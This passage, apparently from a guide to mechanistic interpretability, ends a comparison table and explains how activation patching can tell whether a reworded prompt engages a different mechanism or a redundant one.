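| Similar | Similar, but only one circuit includes the node | The node is close to the cutoff |

If rewording a prompt really changes a node's effect, the model may be using a different mechanism, or it may be using the same mechanism but with a redundant one active in only one of the wordings. Patching the suspected redundant mechanisms both separately and together can help distinguish these cases.
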